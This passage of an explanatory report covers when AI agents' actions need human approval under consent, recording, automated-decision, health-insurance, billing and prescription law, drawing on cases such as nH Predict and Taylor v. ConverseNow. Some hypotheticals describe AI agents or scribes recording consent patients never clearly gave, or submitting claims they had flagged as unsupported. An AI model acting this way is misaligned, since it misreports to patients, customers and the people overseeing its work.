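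Something similar happened at Twitter without an AI agent. Over the 2018 Christmas holidays, Twitter's American parent company received a report of a bug that had made some users' private posts public. Its lawyers recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019, but staff skipped the step that would have alerted the data protection officer. The Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible learned of the breach on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January and fined it €450,000 in December 2020.

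US banks have even less time to report serious computer incidents. They must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a bank's approval gate allows the legal department 24 hours and then the head of risk another 24, the notice can arrive 12 hours late even though both met their deadlines.

A check on tool calls would not catch any of this, just as it would not catch a missed renewal date. The company needs a timer that starts when the event occurs and alerts a deputy while there is still time to act. Approvers should also see the request with the most urgent deadline first, not the oldest request.

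A short first notice can make a reporting deadline easier to meet. The GDPR lets companies supply information in phases, and the European Data Protection Board's guidance confirms that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. US banks can give their notice by email or telephone. A company could therefore approve a brief template in advance and let the agent send it a few hours before the deadline if nobody has responded. The notice would state only that an incident had occurred and details would follow.

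That default would be reckless for a court brief or a set of accounts, where an unchecked false statement can be worse than a delay. The agent should warn a person early enough to request more time. Courts can often extend a deadline for a brief but have much less freedom to extend the deadline for starting an appeal, so the clock needs to record which kind of deadline applies.

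## Obtaining consent and making automated decisions about people

Managers can approve a court filing or an advertisement themselves, but a sales call may also need the customer's permission, which nobody inside the company can give.

Suppose a furniture chain uses a voice agent, an AI agent that talks on the phone, to sell sofas on instalments. The agent calls past customers, records the conversation, asks about income and rent, and approves or refuses a payment plan before hanging up. Different laws govern the call, the recording and the decision, and a customer who has agreed to be called has not necessarily agreed to be recorded or to have an AI agent make the decision.

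### Permission to call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a US law from 1991, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, the caller needs the prior express consent of the person called, as Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that calls using AI-generated voices remain legal within the existing restrictions.

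The FCC's rules require written consent for telemarketing calls that use an AI voice, even if an employee controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The artificial-voice rule does not apply when an employee reads the same script in their own voice. National Law Review describes a case in which a court dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had heard only a live person's voice from the caller. A company that replaces its salespeople with an AI voice agent therefore takes on a new duty to get written consent, even if its offer stays the same.

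People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call without having to show that they lost money. A court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. If the chain's agent calls 10,000 customers without valid consent, the chain could owe $5 million, or up to $15 million if the violations were wilful or knowing. By comparison, the campaign would earn $40,000 if it sold 100 sofas at a profit of $400 each.

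A $500 risk per call falls below most spending limits, so checking calls individually could miss the problem. The company needs to check consent for the whole list before the agent starts calling.

Whether consent is valid now depends partly on where the case is heard. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the TCPA requires only prior express consent for any type of prerecorded call. The customer had given the pest-control company his mobile number when he signed up for a service plan, and later confirmed that it could call him, according to 600 Camp's *Pest Control* (2026). He argued that he had meant the number for appointment reminders and similar messages, but the court said he had never set that limit or objected to the calls.

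The FCC's written-consent rule still applies where courts have not limited it, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*. If the chain's customers gave their numbers for delivery updates, that might count as consent to a sales call for a customer in Houston, but probably not for one in Los Angeles. A phone number does not reliably show where its owner lives, so a company with a national list is safer getting written consent from everyone.

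*Bradford* relied on Supreme Court decisions under which courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026). A court could therefore also reject the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices, though that seems unlikely because "artificial voice" is a fair description of synthetic speech. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports that plaintiffs in a proposed Texas class action are already suing law firms that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients.

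Political callers may get looser rules. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has asked the FCC to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls with AI voices. The change would not apply to commercial calls. The FCC was considering the request in October, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center opposes the request, and Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warns of deepfakes that imitate familiar voices.

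### Permission to record

US federal law generally lets one party to a call record it without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) has three relevant sections:

- Section 631 forbids a third party to listen in without the consent of everyone on the call.
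- Section 632 forbids anyone, including a participant, to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.
- Section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, whether or not they are confidential.

A plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to ZwillGen's *SB 690 Passes the California Legislature* (2026). If 1,200 of the chain's 10,000 customers are in California and the agent records them all without consent, the chain could face claims of $6 million on top of the damages for the calls themselves.

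*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most useful ruling on voice agents so far. Eliza Taylor said that she phoned a Domino's restaurant and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice, without knowing that it belonged to ConverseNow, a company that runs phone-ordering agents for restaurants. ConverseNow argued that there is no privacy interest in pizza toppings. The judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because the card details could make the call confidential.

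ConverseNow also argued that it was only a tool of the restaurant, like a tape recorder, and so could not be a third party under section 631. Some courts accept this defence unless the vendor uses the data for its own purposes. Others, including the judge in *Taylor*, reject it if the vendor is merely capable of doing so. ConverseNow's website advertised that its system learned from millions of calls, so the judge readily concluded that it had this capability.

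A line in a vendor's privacy policy about improving its products can therefore change the legal status of every call. The chain can reduce this risk by running the agent on its own systems or by choosing a vendor that has no technical means of reusing the recordings. The chain would still need consent under the other two sections. If it hires a vendor that breaks section 631, the chain may be liable too, because the section covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, [or] employs" the eavesdropper.

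Plaintiffs have brought similar claims against AI note-takers, which transcribe meetings, and software that analyses customer calls:

| Case | Tool | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Voice agent for restaurant orders | Claims allowed to proceed, August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Analysis of customer calls | Claim allowed to proceed, November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Phone system with AI transcripts | Federal claim dismissed, January 2026; plaintiff filed an amended complaint |
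| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed, July 2026; plaintiffs amended their complaint |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Meeting note-taker | Core claims allowed to proceed, August 2026 |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Voice agent for restaurant orders | Filed July 2026 |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Note-taker with no visible presence in the meeting | Filed July 2026 |

These rulings decide only whether a complaint can proceed, so none of them establishes that a company broke the law. The two dismissals had narrow grounds. In *Lisota*, the plaintiff had sued only under federal law, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). In *Thele*, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed.

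Otter argued that it only provides a service at the meeting host's direction. The judge let the claims continue because Otter had allegedly kept conversations to develop its own machine-learning models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

Warning callers that a call "will be recorded" may not be enough to obtain their consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson*, a case whose plaintiff heard this warning when she phoned a Chipotle restaurant. She argues that the warning did not disclose that another company was receiving the conversation and using it for its own purposes.

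California has since narrowed CIPA, but the change does not help here. SB 690, signed on 30 September 2026, ends private lawsuits under the act's "pen register" provisions over tracking on websites and apps, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Claims under the three recording sections survive, according to Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature Advances SB 690* (2026).

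The furniture chain's agent should therefore begin by saying that it is an AI and who runs it, asking to record, and explaining what will happen to the recording. In case the customer says no, the chain needs an employee who can take over or another way for the customer to apply. The agent cannot just stop recording and carry on, because it has to process speech to answer.

### Permission to decide

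Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a refused payment plan could well qualify.

A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

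In its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who had made the decision to refuse a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but argued that the bank had made the decision.

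The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Without this reading, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency did not have to.

Suppose the chain's agent gives each caller in Germany a score out of 100, and an employee refuses everyone below 50 without looking at anything else. The agent's score determines the outcome, even though the employee sends the refusal. If an outside vendor produces the score, the vendor may owe the caller an explanation. The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, so the case would be harder if the employee overruled one score in ten.

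Decisions about small sums can count too. In an Austrian case, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The same court ruled in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data. A company could not safely exempt such decisions by setting a money limit.

California's rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, when a business uses it for a "significant decision". That means providing or denying someone:

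- financial or lending services
- housing
- education enrolment or opportunities
- work, including independent contracting and pay
- healthcare services

The rules count instalment plans as financial services and cover approvals as well as refusals, so they would still apply if the chain let the agent accept customers and sent only the refusals to an employee. But they exempt personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so they matter less to banks than to landlords and employers.

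California's regulations on automated decisionmaking technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. They must tell people in advance that they use it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let people opt out. A business often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. A new use also needs a risk assessment before it starts, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). For uses that began before 2026, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

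Human involvement can take a tool outside the California definition. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules set no minimum review time, but an employee who confirms 200 of the agent's decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each, which seems too short to weigh a customer's income, rent and payment history.

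Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems, before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which instead covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments and concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

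Colorado's new AI law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties by the same date (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

| Law | Decisions covered | What human review changes |
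|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision outside the rule only if the person does not rely too heavily on the output |
| California | Finance, housing, education, work, healthcare | Takes the tool outside the rules if the review meets the three conditions |
| Colorado | The same areas, plus insurance and essential government services | May change nothing, if the tool still materially influences the result |

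A company operating in all three places could satisfy California's rules by adding a careful reviewer and still have duties in Colorado. In the EU, an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness may also be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, regardless of who reviews its work.

### Why an agent's click is weak evidence of consent

When a purchasing agent clicks "I agree" on a supplier's terms, it can bind the company that gave it the task. But consent to a call, a recording or a use of personal data has to come from the person affected. If an agent ticks a box marked "customer agrees to marketing calls", the tick alone doesn't show that the customer agreed.

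In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which sales staff, rather than an AI agent, had ticked consent boxes for customers. Orange Romania, a phone company, kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on the ticked boxes in their contracts as proof of consent. The court held that such a contract does not prove consent if the company ticked the box before the customer signed.

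Farley and Saladrigas describe two California lawsuits over AI tools that record medical visits and write the doctor's notes. The patients allege that nobody asked for their consent, and that the notes falsely say they were told about the recording and agreed to it. A language model trained on many medical notes could add such a statement just because such notes usually include one.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For telemarketing with an artificial voice, the FCC's rules require a signed agreement, which can be electronic. The agreement must include the phone number and clearly authorise the seller to make such calls, and the seller may not make signing it a condition of buying anything.

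A voice agent can easily fall short of this. Suppose it asks whether the chain may use the recording to train its software, and the customer answers, "Sure, whatever, when does the sofa come?" The agent logs a yes, though the customer may not have taken in the question. The chain would have better evidence if the customer pressed a key or signed a form sent by text message, and a separate system stored the response with the exact wording of the question. The agent should not have permission to edit that record.

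One person's agreement also does not cover everyone else. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had accepted Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Otter's policy, by contrast, makes account holders responsible for getting consent from the other people in a meeting, and the plaintiffs suing Otter argue that this is not enough, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). If an employee's agent accepts an AI note-taker's terms, it has not obtained consent from the clients on the call.

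It is less clear whether a customer has consented when their own AI assistant clicks "I agree" on a privacy notice. The customer chose to use the assistant but may never have seen the notice, so it is hard to call the consent informed.

### Triggers for consent and decisions

The laws on calls, recordings and decisions suggest five triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
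| Collects or records consent | Marks a customer as willing to receive calls | Software requires the customer's own signature or response |
| Receives a withdrawal of consent | Hears "stop calling me" | The agent records it at once, without approval |
| Contacts people by a regulated channel | Starts a campaign with an AI voice | A person approves the list and script; software blocks numbers without matching consent |
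| Uses data for a new purpose | Sends call recordings to a model's developer | A person compares the use with what customers were told |
| Decides about someone's job, credit, housing, education or care | Refuses a payment plan | A qualified person decides, or the company meets the rules for automated decisions |

Requiring a manager to approve the action in the second row would do harm. The FCC gives callers up to ten business days to honour a request to stop, and the agent could call the same customer several times while the request waited for approval. Restoring a number to the call list is riskier than removing it, and software should refuse to do it without fresh consent from the customer.

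The new-purpose trigger is the hardest to detect from a tool call. Copying 10,000 recordings to a folder looks the same whether the folder holds backups or training data for the vendor's next model. The company has to label the data with the purposes customers agreed to and label each destination with its use, so that software can compare the two.

For the last trigger, the company also needs to look for decisions that the agent does not present as decisions. If the agent tells customers with low scores that "no plans are available today", it has refused them credit, even if its log shows only a completed call.

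## Deciding and billing health insurance claims

California's rules on automated decisions cover both approving and refusing a payment plan. Health insurance laws, by contrast, often let software approve a treatment but allow only a clinician to refuse it. Hospitals and clinics also use software to bill insurers, and when the insurer is the government, a repeated error in the billing codes can lead to very large penalties.

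### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of those eligible get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. In November 2023, customers of UnitedHealth, which sells these plans, sued over nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth.

nH Predict estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. Although nH Predict is not an AI agent, an agent with access to an insurer's claims system could act on the same kind of prediction.

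Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He began physiotherapy in a nursing home once the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealth paid for his stay from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His physiotherapist was still recording paralysis and weakness. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

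The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. If the company averaged the target over many patients, individual stays could have varied more, but staff would still have had little reason to extend any one of them.

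UnitedHealth denies this and describes its process in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors applies Medicare's criteria to the patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help decide when to review a stay.

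Even on this account, the tool could affect who loses cover. Suppose two patients recover at the same pace, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 30 for the other. A coordinator might review the first patient's stay on day 14 and refer it to a doctor, who ends the cover before anyone has asked whether the second patient still needs to be there. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment, so the dispute is partly about how freely they can depart from the prediction.

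In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told private plans that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

### What the 90 percent figure measures

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. They base this on an allegation that patients win more than 90 percent of their appeals to the company or a federal administrative law judge. The complaint makes the allegation "upon information and belief" and gives no count of appeals. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that the figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market.

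Even an accurate reversal rate would cover only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs say that about 0.2 percent of denials are appealed, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. If both rates were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate across all denials would be unknown.

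Better figures are available for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that in 2023 the plans decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment, and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. The plans therefore reversed roughly 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten. Some of those denials may have been reasonable at the time, if the doctor supplied missing records later. The figures also mix decisions by people and by software.

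Some of the UnitedHealth plaintiffs lost their appeals to independent reviewers, but that doesn't prove the denials were right. One reviewer upheld the decision to end Carol Clemens's nursing-home coverage. According to the complaint, she fell three days after going home, and doctors soon found severe bleeding in her brain.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

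### The promise that people would decide

In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). It let the two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise.

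A company can therefore create a trigger by what it tells customers. If it says a person will decide their claims, letting an agent decide them may breach the contract even where no law forbids it. Whoever sets the agent's permissions needs to read the customer documents as well as the regulations.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design, staff incentives and oversight. The company must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

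The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions or whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court told both sides to propose extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

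### State laws that reserve denials to clinicians

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), or SB 1120, has governed insurers' use of AI in California since January 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues must make that determination and must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

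California already had a rule on who could deny coverage for care, and SB 1120 extended it to software. Insurers can still use AI in reviews, but the tool must consider the patient's own records and cannot rely solely on group data. Regulators can inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

An insurer in California must also give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for a denial. Glennette Kell, one of the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, says the company refused to tell her which doctor had ended her cover. SB 1120 would not have helped her, because she lived in Oregon and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to self-insured employer plans, in which the employer pays the claims.

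Several other states have adopted similar laws, with important differences in wording:

- **Texas**, from September 2025, forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- **Maryland**, from October 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- **Nebraska**, from January 2026, forbids AI to be the sole basis for such a decision on medical necessity.
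- **Arizona**, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally.

Suppose an agent recommends denying coverage for a back operation and drafts the reasons, and a doctor reads the patient's file before signing the denial. This would probably satisfy Nebraska's law, because the doctor's own review is a separate basis for the decision. It is riskier in Texas, where the patient could argue that the agent partly made the decision.

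Requiring a doctor to review claims does not guarantee that the review is careful. Potter describes a lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, alleging that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

### A trigger that depends on the outcome

An insurer's agent may use the same tool to approve and deny claims, changing only the value in a status field. The approval gate therefore has to check the outcome the agent enters and hold denials for a clinician to review.

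The difference is justified because an agent that wrongly refuses a $900 scan may cause the patient to miss weeks of treatment, which a successful appeal cannot restore. If it wrongly approves the scan, the insurer loses money but may be able to recover some of it.

The gate also has to apply to delays and partial approvals, because an agent that approves 10 of 30 requested days has denied the other 20.

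| What the agent does | Effect on the patient | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the full request | Care can go ahead | Agent acts within set limits; staff audit a sample |
| Approves part of the request | Patient loses the rest | Clinician decides |
| Asks for more records | Care may start later | Agent asks only for records that are needed and missing |
| Brings forward a review | Cover may end sooner | Coordinator confirms the date from the patient's condition |
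| Leaves a request unanswered | Patient waits | Timer alerts a clinician before the deadline |

In California, the insurer normally has five business days to decide after it gets the information it needs, and at most 72 hours in urgent cases. If denials are held for a doctor to review, the review has to fit within those limits.

Lawyers disagree about whether SB 1120 lets software approve care without a clinician. The law forbids software to deny, delay or modify care, and that list omits approvals. But the law also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read that phrase as including determinations that lead to an approval. The reading that allows software to approve care seems more natural, because a separate provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. A cautious insurer might still have a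 clinician approve the standards that the agent applies.

Approving claims can also cause legal trouble. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers with self-insured plans are suing UnitedHealth, accusing it of improperly approving claims. A company that approves claims for a self-insured plan is spending the employer's money, so its agent needs a spending limit and fraud checks even if it only approves claims.

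### Insurers' case for automation

Insurers argue that automation makes decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. National figures support this argument to some extent, because Medicare Advantage plans approved about 94 percent of requests in 2023. If each request took ten minutes to review by hand, reviewing all 50 million would take more than 8 million hours, while reviewing only the 3.2 million denials would take about 530,000. The actual saving would be smaller, because software would also have to refer some requests that a clinician would then approve.

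Automating only approvals would therefore provide much of the benefit without letting software refuse anyone. In June 2025 large US insurers pledged to issue at least 80 percent of electronic prior-authorisation approvals in real time by 2027, if the requests include the necessary records. They also said medical professionals would continue to review requests refused for clinical reasons.

UnitedHealth also argues in its court filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control spending, and that reviewing care for medical necessity is an accepted way to do so. Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients. But insurers save money on wrongful denials too, so lower spending alone does not mean that a tool works.

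Consistency has a similar weakness. A fixed rule would reach the same decision on the same file every time, while two doctors might disagree. But if the rule underestimates how long people with a certain injury take to recover, it makes the same mistake for all of them.

### Medicare's own pilot

The federal government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which previously required little prior authorisation. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years.

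In a Medicare pilot, private technology companies review requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. A doctor can treat a patient without asking in advance, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

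Like the state laws, WISeR lets only a licensed clinician decide that a request fails Medicare's requirements. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients keep their usual right to appeal once Medicare denies a claim. Medicare also audits the companies.

The main objection is that Medicare pays these companies a share of the savings from care they prevent, so a company that refuses more requests can earn more. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

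After eleven months, it is too early to judge how the pilot has affected patients' health. A useful evaluation would report how long patients waited, how many refusals reviewers reversed, and what happened to patients whose doctors never resubmitted after a refusal.

### Billing the government

Hospitals and clinics can use agents to read a doctor's notes, choose a billing code for each service and submit the claim. When the claim goes to Medicare or another public programme, the False Claims Act makes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, or causes someone else to submit one, liable to the government. A software vendor could therefore be sued as well as the clinic.

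"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge that the claim is false, and deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest coding mistake is not enough to meet this standard. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the test is what the defendant actually believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed.

A defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, the Justice Department set that penalty at between $14,308 and $28,619. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a billing clerk whose warnings are ignored may file the lawsuit.

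Suppose a clinic's agent codes simple follow-up visits as complex ones, for which Medicare pays $40 more. It submits 500 such claims before a clerk notices and emails the manager. The manager does nothing, and the agent submits another 1,500.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 500 | 1,500 |
| Overpayment | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Likely state of mind | Honest mistake, if the clinic had tested the agent properly | Reckless disregard or worse |
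| Possible liability | Repay $20,000 | $180,000 in triple damages plus at least $21.5 million in penalties |

Settlements are usually far smaller than the maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines may limit what a court can award. Even so, almost all the potential liability comes from the number of claims rather than the $60,000.

The clinic must also report and return the $20,000 overpayment from the first 500 claims within 60 days of identifying it, though it can pause that deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith. Knowingly keeping the money can violate the False Claims Act too, even though the original claims were honest mistakes.

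The clinic's liability is less clear if only the agent detects the problem. Suppose the agent recorded "notes may not support this code" beside 300 claims but submitted them anyway. A court might not treat those warnings as the clinic's knowledge, but a clinic that never reads such warnings would find it harder to deny reckless disregard.

A limit on the value of each claim would not catch a $40 error. Instead, the clinic can have trained coders check a random sample of claims, and it can watch for sudden changes, such as complex visits rising from 30 to 55 percent of the total. Once anyone questions a code, the agent should stop submitting claims that use it until a person has resolved the question.

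Additions to a patient's record need closer control. Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members, so an agent that adds a diagnosis can increase the payment even if the patient receives no treatment. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they submitted unsupported diagnoses to raise their Medicare payments. An agent can reasonably flag a diagnosis that may be missing, but the clinician who saw the patient should decide whether it belongs in the record.

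## Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

A clinic cannot copy the insurance rule that lets software approve requests and leaves refusals to clinicians. An agent that wrongly approves a scan costs the insurer money, but one that wrongly approves a prescription gives the patient a medicine that may harm them.

In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to the health-technology company Doctronic. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some state rules so that companies can test products. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*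 (2026).

### How a renewal works

The state's contract with the company, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 medicines. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. A renewal goes through five steps:

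1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the medicine and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
4. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
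5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

A doctor also takes over if the case is complex, if information conflicts, or if the patient or pharmacist asks.

The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the policy office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But it includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either drug safely.

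The fourth step relies heavily on what patients know and choose to mention. According to a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose a man takes a blood-pressure pill, and a hospital test last month showed that his kidneys were getting worse. If he never heard the result, the system may have only a valid prescription and a patient with no complaints to go on.

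In May the policy office considered requiring access to medical records for renewal, but recommended only encouraging it. Under its proposal, Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and would note why anyone declined both. The office cited an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew medicines with little information. It conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

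### From full review to sampling

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month |

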